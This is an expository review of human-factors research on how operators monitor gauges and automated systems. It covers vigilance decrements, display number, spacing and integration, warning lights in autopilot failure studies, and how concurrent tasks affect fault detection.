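### Why more displays can weaken the vigilance decrement

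Adding displays can lower detection while making the vigilance decrement look smaller. Jerison asked observers to watch three displays at once and, in a 1963 report, described a decrement that began with the first signal instead of after five or ten minutes. Adams, however, listed two of Jerison's 1957 multi-display experiments among studies that had found no decrement.

A very early drop in detection could reconcile these accounts, because researchers usually average detection over long blocks of time. For example, if a person detected 90% of signals in the first three minutes and 50% after that, they would average 54% in the first half-hour and 50% in the second. Comparing the half-hours would show a decrement of 4 percentage points instead of 40. With one display, the same person might decline slowly from 90% to 70% over the hour, which would produce a larger measured decrement even though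 their overall detection was much better.

Another, simpler explanation may be that people miss signals with many displays mainly because they are looking elsewhere. That problem exists from the first minute and need not grow, so adding displays would lower detection throughout the session without making it decline faster.

Adams tested a third idea, that a fuller screen keeps people more alert because alertness depends on how much stimulation a task provides. The results did not support it, since responses slowed as much with 36 symbols as with 6. But half the people in the 1961 experiment had to decide whether the changed symbol was above or below the middle of the screen and whether its number was odd or even, and their responses did not slow reliably during the three hours with either number of symbols. Having to make a decision about each signal seems to have kept them from slowing.

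In the experiments of 1966 and 1977, by contrast, the decrement was larger when there were more symbols. One explanation, proposed by Jerison and Pickett, is that finding a signal rewards the effort of looking. If there are more symbols but no more signals, people more often look and find nothing, so they gradually stop making the effort. In some support of this, Howell and colleagues found that the decrement with many symbols disappeared when they presented signals about twice as often. But by the same theory, Adams's observers with 36 symbols should have shown a large decrement, because they had only 12 signals an hour, and they did not. Thackray and colleagues had no ready explanation for the difference. Adding displays sometimes makes attention fade faster, but nobody yet knows under what conditions.

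### Fault frequency, distance and knowing where to look

In the 1961 comparison, Adams and colleagues kept the total number of signals at about 36 in three hours, whether the display had 6 symbols or 36. Each symbol therefore changed about six times on the smaller display but only about once on the larger one. Someone using the larger display could have watched a given symbol for a long time without seeing it change, and might have been slower to check it for that reason alone.

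Evidence on signal frequency alone is mixed. In an earlier experiment, Adams and Lawrence Boulter kept the display at six symbols and presented signals either once a minute or once every five minutes. Observers caught at least 96% of signals in every condition, and their response times did not differ reliably. This suggests that frequency matters little with six symbols, but the 1966 experiment suggests it matters more with many symbols, since more frequent signals removed the decline over time. Frequency may matter only when searching the whole display takes long enough that people are tempted to cut the search short.

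The distance between displays also matters. Adams and Boulter mounted four small number displays on a curved track around the observer and changed only the spacing, so that the outer two were 18, 36, 72 or 144 degrees apart. At the two narrowest settings, people could see all four displays by moving their eyes, but at the widest they had to turn their heads. Spacing reliably affected response times, although observers detected 98% of signals overall. It did not affect how much they slowed over the session. If an experimenter added gauges by extending the panel sideways, some of the effect on response times would come from the added distance, and the experimenter might wrongly attribute it all to the number of gauges.

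Grouping affects how quickly people notice changes, even when the screen stays the same size. With six symbols, people took longer to notice a change on a symbol that stood apart from the other five, and this delay grew as the session went on. They seem to have concentrated on the cluster, where most signals occurred. Faults may therefore take longer to notice on a gauge added in a far corner of a panel than on one added beside the existing gauges.

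In another experiment, Adams and Boulter kept the number of displays and the distance between them constant, and varied how well people could predict where the next signal would appear. Eighty people watched three displays spread over 144 degrees for two and a half hours. For half of them, signals appeared in a fixed order, from left to right and then back. For the others, the order was random. The researchers also made the timing either regular or irregular. People responded fastest when they knew both where and when to look. Not knowing where to look slowed them much more than not knowing when.

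People with a predictable order still had to turn from one display to the next, but they could do so before the signal came, while people with a random order had to keep searching. An added gauge therefore makes faults harder to detect partly because it adds one more place where the next fault might be. If faults always occurred on the same two gauges and people knew this, adding six more that never failed should make detection only slightly harder.

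An experiment could use that fact to isolate the number of gauges. The panel would have eight gauges in every condition, always in the same positions. In the four-gauge condition, the experimenter would tell people that four of the eight never fail, and would scatter these among the others so that the eyes had about as far to travel. Three conditions would then be enough:

- four gauges that can fail, with 16 faults in total;
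- eight gauges that can fail, with 16 faults in total;
- eight gauges that can fail, with 32 faults in total.

An eight-gauge condition with 16 faults matches the four-gauge condition in total faults, and one with 32 faults matches it in faults per gauge. If detection were lower in both, fault frequency could not explain the difference. The method is imperfect because a moving pointer can attract a person's eye even when they know it doesn't matter.

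### When automation handles most of the faults

Most experiments on automation failure have kept the number of gauges fixed and changed something else. The MATB automation studies described earlier used four gauges throughout. *Monitoring automated system single failure vigilance and task complexity effects* also used four in its flight task, and compared people who only monitored with people who had other work to do. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) used three automated displays and changed the workload.

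Conference programmes show a similar choice of subjects. *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998) included a paper by Dennis Vincenzi and Mustapha Mouloua on how age affects the monitoring of automation failures. *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (Vincenzi, 2004) included papers on unreliable automation, alarm thresholds and the control of several robots at different levels of automation. No title in either collection mentions the number of gauges. Some experimenters may have varied it without saying so in the title, but it was clearly not a central concern.

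How well the vigilance results apply to automation is therefore uncertain. Two differences probably make extra gauges more harmful when people are supervising automation. First, Adams's observers and the students in the radar experiment only had to watch, whereas people who supervise automation usually have other work. By the scanning formula, doubling the gauges reduces detections far more when a person can watch them only a fifth of the time. Second, automation failures are rarer than faults, so people have less reason to keep checking each gauge. At 87.5% reliability, going from 4 MATB gauges to 16 with the same total number of faults would lengthen the average time between failures on a given gauge from 20 minutes to 80, which is longer than many experiments last.

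However, a faulty gauge can be easier to spot than the 999, which a student watching 16 aircraft had to find by reading text. A well-designed panel can give every gauge the same normal pointer position, so a faulty one stands out and people don't have to read them all.

### Watching a road, or several vehicles

Researchers have also made monitoring more demanding without adding gauges. Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested 60 licensed drivers in a simulated car that steered and kept its speed by itself (Rice University, *Warning*, 2019). For 40 minutes, the drivers watched for cars stopped at intersections with their front ends sticking out into the drivers' lane. The automation could not detect these cars, so each one counted as an automation failure, and the driver had to respond by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

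The simulated road was foggy, and each stopped car was visible for only about a third of a second. About one in 19 was dangerous. Half the drivers passed a stopped car every four seconds, and the other half passed one every two seconds. Within each group, half the drivers saw the cars alternate between the left and right sides of the road, while the others saw them on either side at random. Drivers detected fewer dangerous cars when the cars came more often and when their side was unpredictable. Even in the first ten minutes, the best group caught only about 88% of the dangerous cars. Accuracy fell by between 7 and 21% over the whole drive, according to Rice University.

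Every condition had two places to watch, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when that number rises. It does show how much the duration of a signal matters. Unpredictable locations slowed Adams and Boulter's observers, but each signal stayed on for five seconds, which gave them time to search the other displays. The drivers' signal lasted only a third of a second. That is shorter than Senders's estimate of 0.4 seconds for a single look at an instrument, so a driver who was looking at the wrong side of the road would often have been too late to see it.

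The faster rate is a closer match to adding gauges. Drivers who passed a car every two seconds had twice as many cars to check and twice as many dangerous ones, which is similar to doubling the gauges while keeping the fault rate on each the same. The more frequent hazards did not make up for the extra checking. These drivers were worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones and more reluctant to press the button. Detection also fell when locations were unpredictable, but the cause is less clear because neither of those measures changed reliably. The decline over time was not reliably steeper in the more demanding conditions, though with 15 drivers per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

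Each additional drone adds instruments to monitor, but also a route to follow, camera images to judge and messages to answer. A person who misses a failure with four drones but not with one may have had too many readings to check, or may have been busy with an image from another aircraft when the failure occurred. To show that the number of instruments caused the misses, an experimenter would have to add drones that only need monitoring.

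## How much do the difficulty and layout of each display matter?

Two panels with the same number of gauges can differ greatly in how hard they are to monitor. A stray pointer is obvious when all the others rest at the same mark, but some displays require a person to remember an earlier reading or compare three numbers to know whether anything is wrong. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, tested how much this difference matters when the automation rarely fails. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) later published the work as a journal article, *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*.

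### Harder displays under reliable automation

In two experiments, Bailey had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while they monitored several cockpit displays for failures. Some displays took more thought to interpret than others, and Bailey varied the reliability of the automation. The second experiment included a test closer to real flying, with a single automation failure to detect over three sessions. Bailey also measured people's trust in the system and their "complacency potential", a general readiness to rely on automation.

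Display difficulty was one of the most important influences on detection. People did worse on the more demanding displays, and kept getting worse on them as they gained experience. Automation that was about as reliable as real equipment also severely impaired monitoring.

In Adams's experiments, people who monitored 36 symbols got faster for about a week, possibly because they had a signal to find every minute and could practise finding it. People who supervise very reliable automation may not improve in the same way, because they see hardly any failures and mostly learn that looking turns up nothing. The student watching Senders's motionless dial learned this within ten minutes and stopped looking.

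The scanning formula from earlier suggests why hard displays may suffer more when people monitor less. Suppose that a look at an easy gauge takes half a second and always reveals a fault. A look at a hard gauge takes a full second and reveals the fault only half the time. With four gauges and a ten-second limit, the formula gives these detection rates:

| Share of time on the gauges | Easy gauges | Hard gauges |
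|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 71% |
| 50% | 92% | 46% |
| 20% | 63% | 22% |

When people cut their monitoring from all of their time to half, detection falls by 7 percentage points on the easy gauges and 25 on the hard ones. A further cut to a fifth of their time lowers it by another 29 points on the easy gauges and 24 on the hard ones. Bailey's participants were flying as well as monitoring, so they never had all their time for the displays. If their detection declined more steeply on hard displays, something other than reduced monitoring time would have to explain it. People may first stop checking the displays that take the most effort.

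A difficult display can also lower fault detection on the other gauges. In Senders's model, halving the error a person can tolerate adds one bit of information to each reading, which lengthens every look at that gauge and leaves less time to look at the others.

The trust ratings are consistent with this. People trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, and those who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were worse at monitoring overall. This doesn't show that trust caused the misses, because higher reliability also makes failures rarer, and people may miss rare failures however much they trust the automation.

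A test with a single failure is realistic but gives only one hit or miss per person. In a group of 20 people with a true detection rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so two such groups could easily differ by 15 or 20 points through chance alone. Adding failures would give a steadier estimate but spoil the test, because people who have seen one failure expect another.

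Displays that differ in mental demand usually look different too, so some of the apparent effect of difficulty may come from how easy a fault is to see.

### Dead autopilots and drifting ones

One fault can be obvious and another nearly invisible on the same instruments. In *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information*, Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues (1968) had 18 pilots each monitor 39 landing approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator. Most were airline pilots, and the group averaged more than 16,000 flying hours. Frosted windows blocked the outside view. The autopilot flew the approach, and when part of it failed, the pilot had to say which part and disconnect it.

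In a *dead* failure, the autopilot stopped responding in pitch (nose up or down) or in roll (banking left or right), and the controls stayed where they were. In a *drift*, the autopilot also slowly moved the control column or wheel. A pitch drift tilted the nose by about a quarter of a degree per second. The pilots missed 39 of 216 dead failures (18%) but only 5 of 216 drifts (2%).

A dead failure is hard to see because an aircraft that is already trimmed and on its approach path at first stays roughly on that path without help. The only evidence is a growing, uncorrected deviation. By the time the pilots responded to a dead failure, the nose had usually moved by less than a degree. A drift, by contrast, moves the controls from the start. Vreuls and colleagues thought the pilots tended to hold the column back when it moved forward, so some may have felt the failure before they saw it.

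Vreuls and colleagues noted that these pilots must have realized very early that something would fail on every approach. Even so, without warning lights, they missed 21 of 72 dead failures (29%), with 30 seconds to notice each one. Their average response took nearly 16 seconds, so most of their detections would probably have counted as misses under the ten-second limit of the MATB gauge task.

Without warning lights, the aircraft descended an average of 146 feet before the pilot responded to a dead failure, compared with 68 feet for a drift. The failures began no higher than 450 feet above the ground.

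A third kind of failure occurred at 50 feet, when the autopilot should have begun to raise the nose for touchdown and didn't. The only warning was a small light that failed to come on. At the usual rate of descent, the pilots had about five seconds before they reached the ground. Vreuls and colleagues concluded that lights that only report the autopilot's current stage are inadequate as failure warnings so close to landing. The MATB gauge task relies on a similar sign, a red light that should be on but isn't, although people doing that task have twice as long to respond and don't risk a crash.

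### What a caution light adds

Vreuls and colleagues compared three levels of warning. At the first level, pilots had only the small flags that appear on an instrument when it loses its signal, and these did not respond to autopilot failures. The second added a caution light, which came on five seconds after an autopilot failure. The third added panels of labelled lights. If the autopilot failed in pitch, for example, the pitch switch lit up red, and the pilot pressed that switch to disconnect it.

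| | No warning light | Caution light | Caution light and labelled lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead failures missed (of 72) | 21 | 16 | 2 |
| Drifts missed (of 72) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average response to dead failures | 15.7 s | 14.3 s | 8.4 s |
| Average response to drifts | 7.2 s | 6.8 s | 7.2 s |
| Wrong responses to dead failures | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| False reports of a dead failure | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, reports that misses decreased when pilots had a caution light. Nearly all the improvement came with the labelled lights. With the caution light alone, there were five fewer misses out of 72, which could easily be chance, and response times did not reliably improve. Wrong responses and false reports rose slightly, and Vreuls and colleagues suspected that the pilots were guessing.

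The pilots may sometimes have overlooked the caution light, but more often they probably saw it and couldn't find what was wrong. During pitch failures with the light alone, they had slightly slowed their descent by the time they responded. Vreuls and colleagues thought the pilots were holding the nose up a little while they worked out the problem. A light that shows only that something has failed doesn't help much if every instrument still looks normal.

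Every pilot flew the approaches without warning lights first, so practice could account for some of the later improvement. But it can't explain the difference between 16 misses and 2 in the other two conditions, because Vreuls and colleagues alternated the order of those conditions from one pilot to the next.

The full system used two lighted switches and a dozen labelled lights, yet the pilots missed the fewest failures with it. A light that stays dark unless something fails adds almost nothing to the scan, so counting every indicator on a panel overstates how much a person has to monitor.

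The warning system in this experiment never missed a failure or raised a false alarm. Designers of real warning systems have to choose how large a deviation should trigger a warning, and a deviation that signals a fault in one situation may be normal in another. A more sensitive setting catches more faults but produces more false alarms, and Vreuls and colleagues expected pilots to take warnings less seriously after many false alarms. A real system would therefore reduce misses by less than the one in this experiment, which cut them from 21 to 2.

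### Reading a gauge and noticing it

The warning-light experiment shows that being easy to notice and being easy to read are separate properties. Examples from flying show how the two can combine.

| | Attracts a look | Does not attract a look |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to read** | An autopilot suddenly rolls the aircraft | An altimeter shows 900 feet when it should show 2,000 |
| **Hard to read** | A caution light comes on, but every instrument looks normal | An autopilot goes dead with no warning light |

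On Flight 401, a louder chime might have helped, but larger numerals on the altimeter would have helped little. When the autopilots failed, the pilots needed a display that identified the failed part, and a brighter caution light would probably not have been enough.

Later simulator studies covered a wider range of faults. Gawron describes one from 1997 in which Beringer and Harris tested 24 pilots with 290 to 10,000 hours of experience. When the aircraft suddenly rolled at 12 to 15 degrees per second, every pilot responded within five seconds. When the nose drifted at 0.2 degrees per second, the slowest pilot took 74 seconds to respond. The fastest took a third of a second, when the nose had moved less than a tenth of a degree, so that response was probably a coincidence.

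The slowest responses, up to 263 seconds, were to an attitude indicator that drifted slowly. This instrument shows whether the aircraft is banking or climbing, and pilots can normally read it at a glance. But a fault in it can be hard to recognize, because a drifting indicator looks just like a healthy one in an aircraft that is slowly tilting. The pilot has to compare it with other instruments to tell the difference.

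The speed of a drift doesn't by itself determine how quickly people notice it. In an earlier study, Beringer gave 29 pilots a pitch drift of 0.2 degrees per second, and they took between 21 and 85 seconds to respond. The pilots in the 1968 experiment responded to a pitch drift of nearly the same speed in about six seconds on average, but they were close to the ground, had a precise path to follow and knew that a failure was coming. Differences in flying experience or in how the researchers timed the responses may also explain some of the gap.

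Gai and Curry introduced errors into two cockpit instruments during automatic landings and found that pilots detected larger errors sooner. The pilots also detected errors in the glide slope indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is above or below its approach path, faster than errors in the airspeed indicator. Only two pilots took part, so the difference between instruments may not hold for other pilots.

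An experimenter could measure reading and noticing separately by testing the same people twice. In the first test, a signal directs them to one gauge and they say whether it is normal. In the second, they monitor the whole panel without prompting. If they judge 95% of faulty gauges correctly when prompted but report only 60% of faults when monitoring, most of their misses come from not looking at the right time. If they do badly in both, the display needs to be clearer.

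### Moving the gauges to the centre of the screen

If people miss failures because they don't look at the automated gauges, an obvious remedy is to put the gauges where people already look. In earlier studies with simulated flight tasks, the manual tasks were in the middle of the screen and the automated gauges were off to the side. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, put the gauges in the centre instead.

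Twelve non-pilots did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while automation handled the gauges. They completed four 30-minute sessions over two days. The automation's reliability stayed at 87.5% for six of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched off the automated fault handling to simulate a complete breakdown.

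Even with the gauges in the center, people whose automation had constant reliability monitored it poorly, while those whose automation varied in reliability did not. Earlier studies had found the same pattern with the gauges at the side. Singh and colleagues also found no sign that people had sacrificed performance on one task to do better on another, and concluded that placing the gauges centrally can't prevent poor monitoring of automation.

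That conclusion is sound, but position may still have an effect. The gauges were in the same place for both groups, which differed in reliability, so the comparison with a side position depends on earlier experiments. With six people in each group, a moderate benefit would also be hard to detect.

The result is consistent with SEEV, the model of gaze described earlier. Moving a gauge to the centre saves little effort on a desktop screen, where the eyes have little distance to travel, and it doesn't change how often people expect a failure. A central position could save much more effort in a wide cockpit or control room, where people may have to turn their heads, as Adams and Boulter's results with widely spaced displays suggest. Even there, a convenient position may not be enough, since the Flight 401 crew had altimeters directly in front of them and didn't notice their descent in time.

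### Combining several gauges into one display

Displays can also combine several readings into a single picture, so that one look replaces several. This is most promising when the readings depend on each other. Carswell and Wickens (1984), in *Stimulus Integrality in Displays of System Input-Output Relationships*, had 24 people monitor two changing systems during three two-hour sessions. In each system, two inputs together determined one output. People saw the values either as bar graphs or as a triangle, and they detected failures faster with the triangle at all three levels of task difficulty.

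A simple invented system shows why the bars could be slower. Suppose the output should always equal the average of the two inputs. If the inputs are 40 and 60, the output should be 50, so an output of 60 means the system has failed, although none of the three values is unusual on its own. Someone who reads the bars one at a time has to remember two of them and calculate. In a single figure, the same failure can appear as a wrong shape.

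A display can also work well without drawing everything as one object. *Object vs Separate Displays for Process Failure Detection* describes two studies in which people performed better with a well-designed bar graph than with a triangle of the kind that had beaten weaker bar graphs. The better bar graph had a strong *emergent feature*, a visible pattern that several elements form together but none has alone. In the invented system, a designer could place the output bar midway between the two input bars. The tops of the three bars would then form a straight line while the system works and a kinked line when it fails, and a person could see the kink without reading any values.

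Carswell and Wickens showed that a triangle display can be better than a particular bar graph. Later studies suggest that the benefit depends on whether the pattern matches what the person needs to know. A triangle that changes shape constantly during normal operation could be worse than separate bars if people have to work out which shapes are normal.

Integration can lower the effective number of gauges, meaning the number of looks it takes to check the whole panel once. How much it helps depends on how long each look takes and how often people overlook the fault. For a person who can spend a fifth of their time on eight gauges, the scanning formula gives a detection rate of 39% with half-second looks and a ten-second limit. If a designer combines the gauges into two figures that people can read just as quickly, the rate rises to 86%. If each look at a combined figure takes twice as long,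 the rate rises only to 63%. If people also overlook the fault in half of those looks, the rate is 39%, the same as with the eight separate gauges.

The four MATB gauges are a less natural candidate, because a fault on one is unrelated to the readings on the others. A row of pointers resting at the same height would still form a line, and a faulty pointer would break it. But the pointers' ordinary movement also breaks the line all the time, so a person would have to watch for a lasting shift. Designers could steady the line by smoothing out the small movements, but a real shift would then appear a little later.

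To act on a failure, people also have to know which part has failed. The kink in the hypothetical bar graph shows that the three values no longer fit together, but, like a caution light, it doesn't show whether the output or one of the inputs is wrong. People still need to see the separate values, which is one reason to prefer a bar graph with a clear pattern to a figure that hides them.

Hospitals face the same design problem because many patient monitors show heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs as separate numbers. According to *Hemodynamic monitoring in the era of digital health*, several studies found that graphical displays help clinicians detect changes faster, diagnose them more accurately or work with less mental effort. Such comparisons usually change the format of the readings as well as their grouping, so they don't isolate the effect of having fewer things to look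 at.

*Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes a display that Drews and Doig designed for intensive care nurses, which combines a graphical object with ordinary numbers. The object's position shows heart rate along one axis and blood pressure along the other. Beside it, line graphs show the past eight hours against a grey band that marks the normal range. Nurses can therefore notice a change in the object and then find its source in the separate readings. According to the review, clinicians may resist a complete redesign of a monitor they know.

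Visual Patient goes further and shows vital signs as an animated human figure. According to *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology*, the figure stops pulsating if the heart stops, and stops breathing if the patient does. A loose cable would also leave the monitor without a heartbeat to show, so the designers made the heart and lungs peach-coloured when the sensors are connected and grey with dashed outlines when they are not. On an ordinary panel, a steady reading can look the same whether all is well or the instrument has stopped working.

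## What happens when other tasks compete with monitoring?

A clear display helps little while the person is looking at something else, as the crew of Flight 401 were. In the MATB, the competing tasks are tracking and fuel management, and researchers can remove both and measure how many more failures people detect.

### Four gauges with and without other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments. In the first, which Parasuraman and colleagues had already reported in 1992, 24 adults did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while the computer handled the gauges. After ten minutes of fully manual practice, they completed four 30-minute sessions. The researchers told them to focus on tracking and fuel, but also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch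 any fault it missed.

For the first 100 minutes, the automation followed one of three schedules:

| Schedule | Reliability in each ten-minute block | Failures for the person to catch in 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant high | 87.5% | 20 |
| Constant low | 56.25% | 70 |
| Variable | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | 45 |

For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off, which left people to catch all 16 faults in each ten-minute block themselves.

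People on the constant schedules detected only about 32% of automation failures, although they had caught more than 75% of faults when they monitored the gauges by hand. These averages come from *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme. People on the variable schedule did not differ reliably from those on the constant schedules in the first ten minutes, but they did better in every later block and were detecting more than 80% of failures after 40 minutes. When the automation stopped altogether, people on the constant schedules improved but still did not catch up with the variable group.

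The number of failures can't explain this. People whose automation had constant low reliability had 70 failures to find, compared with 45 on the variable schedule, but they detected a much smaller share. They did no better than people whose automation had constant high reliability, who had only 20 failures to find.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that this attitude hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. Automation that changes every ten minutes gives the attitude less chance to harden. It is hard to say whether the low detection rate amounts to over-trust, because key presses don't show how often people looked at the gauges or how often they should have.

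In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to monitor. They detected nearly all the failures, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Constant reliability therefore seems to lower detection only when people have other tasks. The evidence that it does no harm when monitoring is the only task is weaker than it looks, however, because detection was so high that any harmful effect would have been hard to see. A harder gauge task, with smaller shifts or a shorter time limit, might have revealed one.

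The scanning formula gives a rough estimate of how much time people may have spent watching the gauges. With four gauges, half-second looks and a ten-second limit, someone who detects 75% of faults spends about 28% of their time on the gauges, while someone who detects 32% spends about 8%. On those assumptions, people cut their monitoring time by nearly three-quarters when the computer took over.

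If so, the variable group must have spent more time on the gauges than the constant group, yet neither their tracking nor their fuel management suffered. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the variable group had not taken effort away from the other tasks. But tracking may not have needed all the attention it was getting. In a companion experiment with the same simulation, the disturbance that moved the target had a maximum frequency of 0.064 Hz. By Senders's rule, people need to look at a signal that slow only about once every eight seconds. Tracking probably takes more looks than that, since people also have to check the effect of their own corrections, but they could still have had time to spare for the gauges.

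### A radar aid that failed twice

Four years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had looked for the same kind of harm and found very little. Forty students watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. They had to notice when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to see, and when two aircraft on the same flight path had the same altitude, which they could discover only by comparing numbers.

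Half the students had a computer aid that announced when two aircraft were at the same altitude. It caught 22 of 24 such cases (about 92%), missing one in the first half-hour and one near the end. The other students had no aid, so Thackray and Touchstone could compare how the two groups handled the two cases the aid missed.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Early event detected | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
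| Late event detected | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average time to detect the early event | 28.2 s | 14.1 s |
| Average time to detect the late event | 26.0 s | 23.9 s |

The aid doubled the time students took to notice its first failure. By the end of the session the difference had almost disappeared, mainly because students without the aid had become slower. Thackray and Touchstone had instead expected students to depend on the aid more and more.

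These students had only one screen to watch and no steering to do, so the result fits the second experiment of 1993. But other differences between the studies may matter as much as the missing tasks. For example, each event on the radar screen lasted 90 seconds, whereas the MATB gauge task had a ten-second limit. Under that limit, many of the detections in the table would have been misses, with or without the aid.

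The instructions also differed. Thackray and Touchstone told the students that backing up the computer was an important part of their job, and suggested that this had kept them motivated. Parasuraman and colleagues told people to focus on tracking and fuel. If people given those instructions neglect the gauges, they could be doing so because of the extra work or because of the priorities they were given. An experimenter could separate these causes by keeping all three tasks and telling half the people that the gauges come first.

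The students with the aid still had to scan the whole screen, because the aid did not report the Xs, which could appear on any aircraft. They found the Xs as quickly as the other students did, and were no slower at the end of the session than at the beginning. In the MATB, by contrast, the computer normally corrects every kind of gauge fault, so a person who trusts it has no similar need to look at the gauges.

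### One failure in half an hour

In the four-gauge experiment mentioned earlier, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman made failures much rarer, at one per 30-minute session. They divided 36 people into three groups of 12. One group did all three flight tasks, with the gauges automated. Another only monitored the automated gauges. The third did a simple vigilance task, judging the size of squares.

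Everyone first did a short practice block by hand. Each participant then had two chances to detect a failure, for a total of 24 per group.

| | Detected in practice by hand | Detected in the main sessions | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges, tracking and fuel | 83% | 58% | 14 of 24 |
| Gauges only | 100% | 88% | 21 of 24 |
| Size of squares | 83% | 42% | 10 of 24 |

Molloy and Parasuraman concluded that people who have other tasks monitor automation poorly even if it fails only once. They also found a vigilance decrement among people doing all three flight tasks and people judging squares, who were more likely to detect a failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who monitored only the gauges did equally well in both periods.

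The two gauge groups differed by seven detections. If all the chances to detect a failure were independent, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20. But each person had two chances, and someone who misses one failure is probably more likely to miss another, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure implies. It does agree with the much larger difference between the two 1993 experiments.

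It is less clear that the extra tasks harmed monitoring more with automation than without it. In the practice sessions, which had no automation, people with all three tasks were 17 percentage points behind people who had only the gauges. In the main sessions they were 29 points behind. Only the additional 12 points could be due to the combination of automation and other work, and in groups of 12 that is three failures out of 24. A study would need many more people to detect an effect of that size reliably.

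The practice block is also a poor baseline because it lasted five minutes, which gave people no time to become tired or bored, while the main sessions lasted 30. Some of the drop from 83% to 58% may come from the longer watch. In Thackray and Touchstone's study, students without a computer aid also got worse over time, going from 20 detections out of 20 early on to 16 out of 20 near the end. Molloy and Parasuraman could have ruled this out with a group that monitored by hand for 30 minutes and had a single fault to find.

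A smaller problem is that the article's text and percentages give different counts of how many people missed the practice signal. Rates of 83%, 100% and 83% mean that two, none and two people out of 12 missed it. A difference of even one or two people matters here. If four people with all three tasks had missed it, their practice score would have been 67%, and the apparent drop in detection with automation would have shrunk from 25 points to 8.

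### Is there a best level of complexity?

People did worst on the simplest task, which no other work interrupted. Molloy and Parasuraman explained this by proposing that vigilance follows an inverted U as a task becomes more complex, because people get bored and their attention drifts when a task is very simple, and they are overloaded when it is very complex. Vigilance would be highest in between, where the task is interesting enough to hold their attention and they can still do it well.

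The idea is plausible and fits Adams's finding that people did not reliably slow down when they had to make a decision about each signal.

But the three groups in the 1996 experiment don't lie on a single scale of complexity. Going from gauges alone to all three flight tasks adds concurrent tasks, whereas going from squares to gauges changes the display, the signal and the judgement required. The size of a square may simply be hard to judge by eye, in which case the square task is "simple" only in having little on the screen. Two of its 12 participants missed the signal even in five minutes of practice, while nobody missed it with the gauges alone.

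The flat result for the gauges alone also has a simple explanation, which is that the group missed only three failures in total, so there was hardly any decline to measure. Any three points form an inverted U when the middle one is highest, whatever produced them.

Thackray and Touchstone's radar task is also hard to reconcile with the theory. It was a single task of some complexity, so it should fall near the top of the curve. Yet students without the aid took 19.8 seconds to find aircraft at the same altitude in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. They did not slow down at finding the Xs on the same screen over those two hours. Thackray and Touchstone believed that fatigue mainly affects events that people have to work out rather than simply see. That would explain why performance declined on one part of the task but not the other, which a single curve for the whole task can't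 do. A defender of the inverted U could reply that comparing altitudes belongs on the overloaded side, but would then need a way to place a task on the curve before anyone has measured the decrement.

A proper test would keep the same four gauges and faults and vary the other work in four or five steps, from none to more than people can manage. If the theory is right, the decrement should be smallest at one of the middle levels. The faults would have to be hard enough that people with no other work still miss some.

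### Which tasks get in the way

Adding a task doesn't always harm monitoring by the same amount. Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel studied this at the University of Illinois by having people either follow a moving target with a joystick or watch an autopilot follow it. A failure was a sudden change in how the system responded to control. In most of their experiments, people noticed failures sooner when they used the joystick, probably because they could feel that it no longer had its usual effect.

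In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1979), five people tried to detect failures with and without a second tracking task. The second task made them worse at detecting failures whether they were steering or watching. A preliminary experiment by Wickens and Kessel, with three people, had found that the advantage of steering over watching grew as the load increased.

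A 1980 study compared how two extra tasks, tracking and mental arithmetic, affected fault detection. According to Gawron, arithmetic impaired detection when people were monitoring the autopilot, but extra tracking did not. When people were steering manually, tracking impaired detection more than arithmetic did.

Wickens and Kessel explained this by assuming that people have several separate mental resources. Watching an autopilot mostly takes seeing and thinking, which arithmetic also needs. Steering takes hand movements, which a second tracking task also needs. Two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same resource, so a fairly easy task can interfere more than a hard one that uses a different resource. If so, automation may only move a person's workload from the hands to the eyes and mind, rather than reduce it.

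In *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, Micalizzi and Wickens (1980) had people monitor an autopilot for failures while responding to symbols as fast as they could. The experimenters sometimes covered the symbols with a mask to make them harder to see, and sometimes made the required response more complicated.

Suppose the mask slows people by 50 milliseconds when they have nothing else to do (the numbers here are invented). If it still slows them by 50 while they monitor the autopilot, the two difficulties add up, and monitoring probably doesn't use the resource that the mask strains. If it slows them by 80, the mask and monitoring are competing for the same resource. In the experiment, the mask slowed people more when they were also monitoring, but the complicated response added the same delay with or without monitoring. Monitoring therefore seems to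 compete much more with seeing than with responding.

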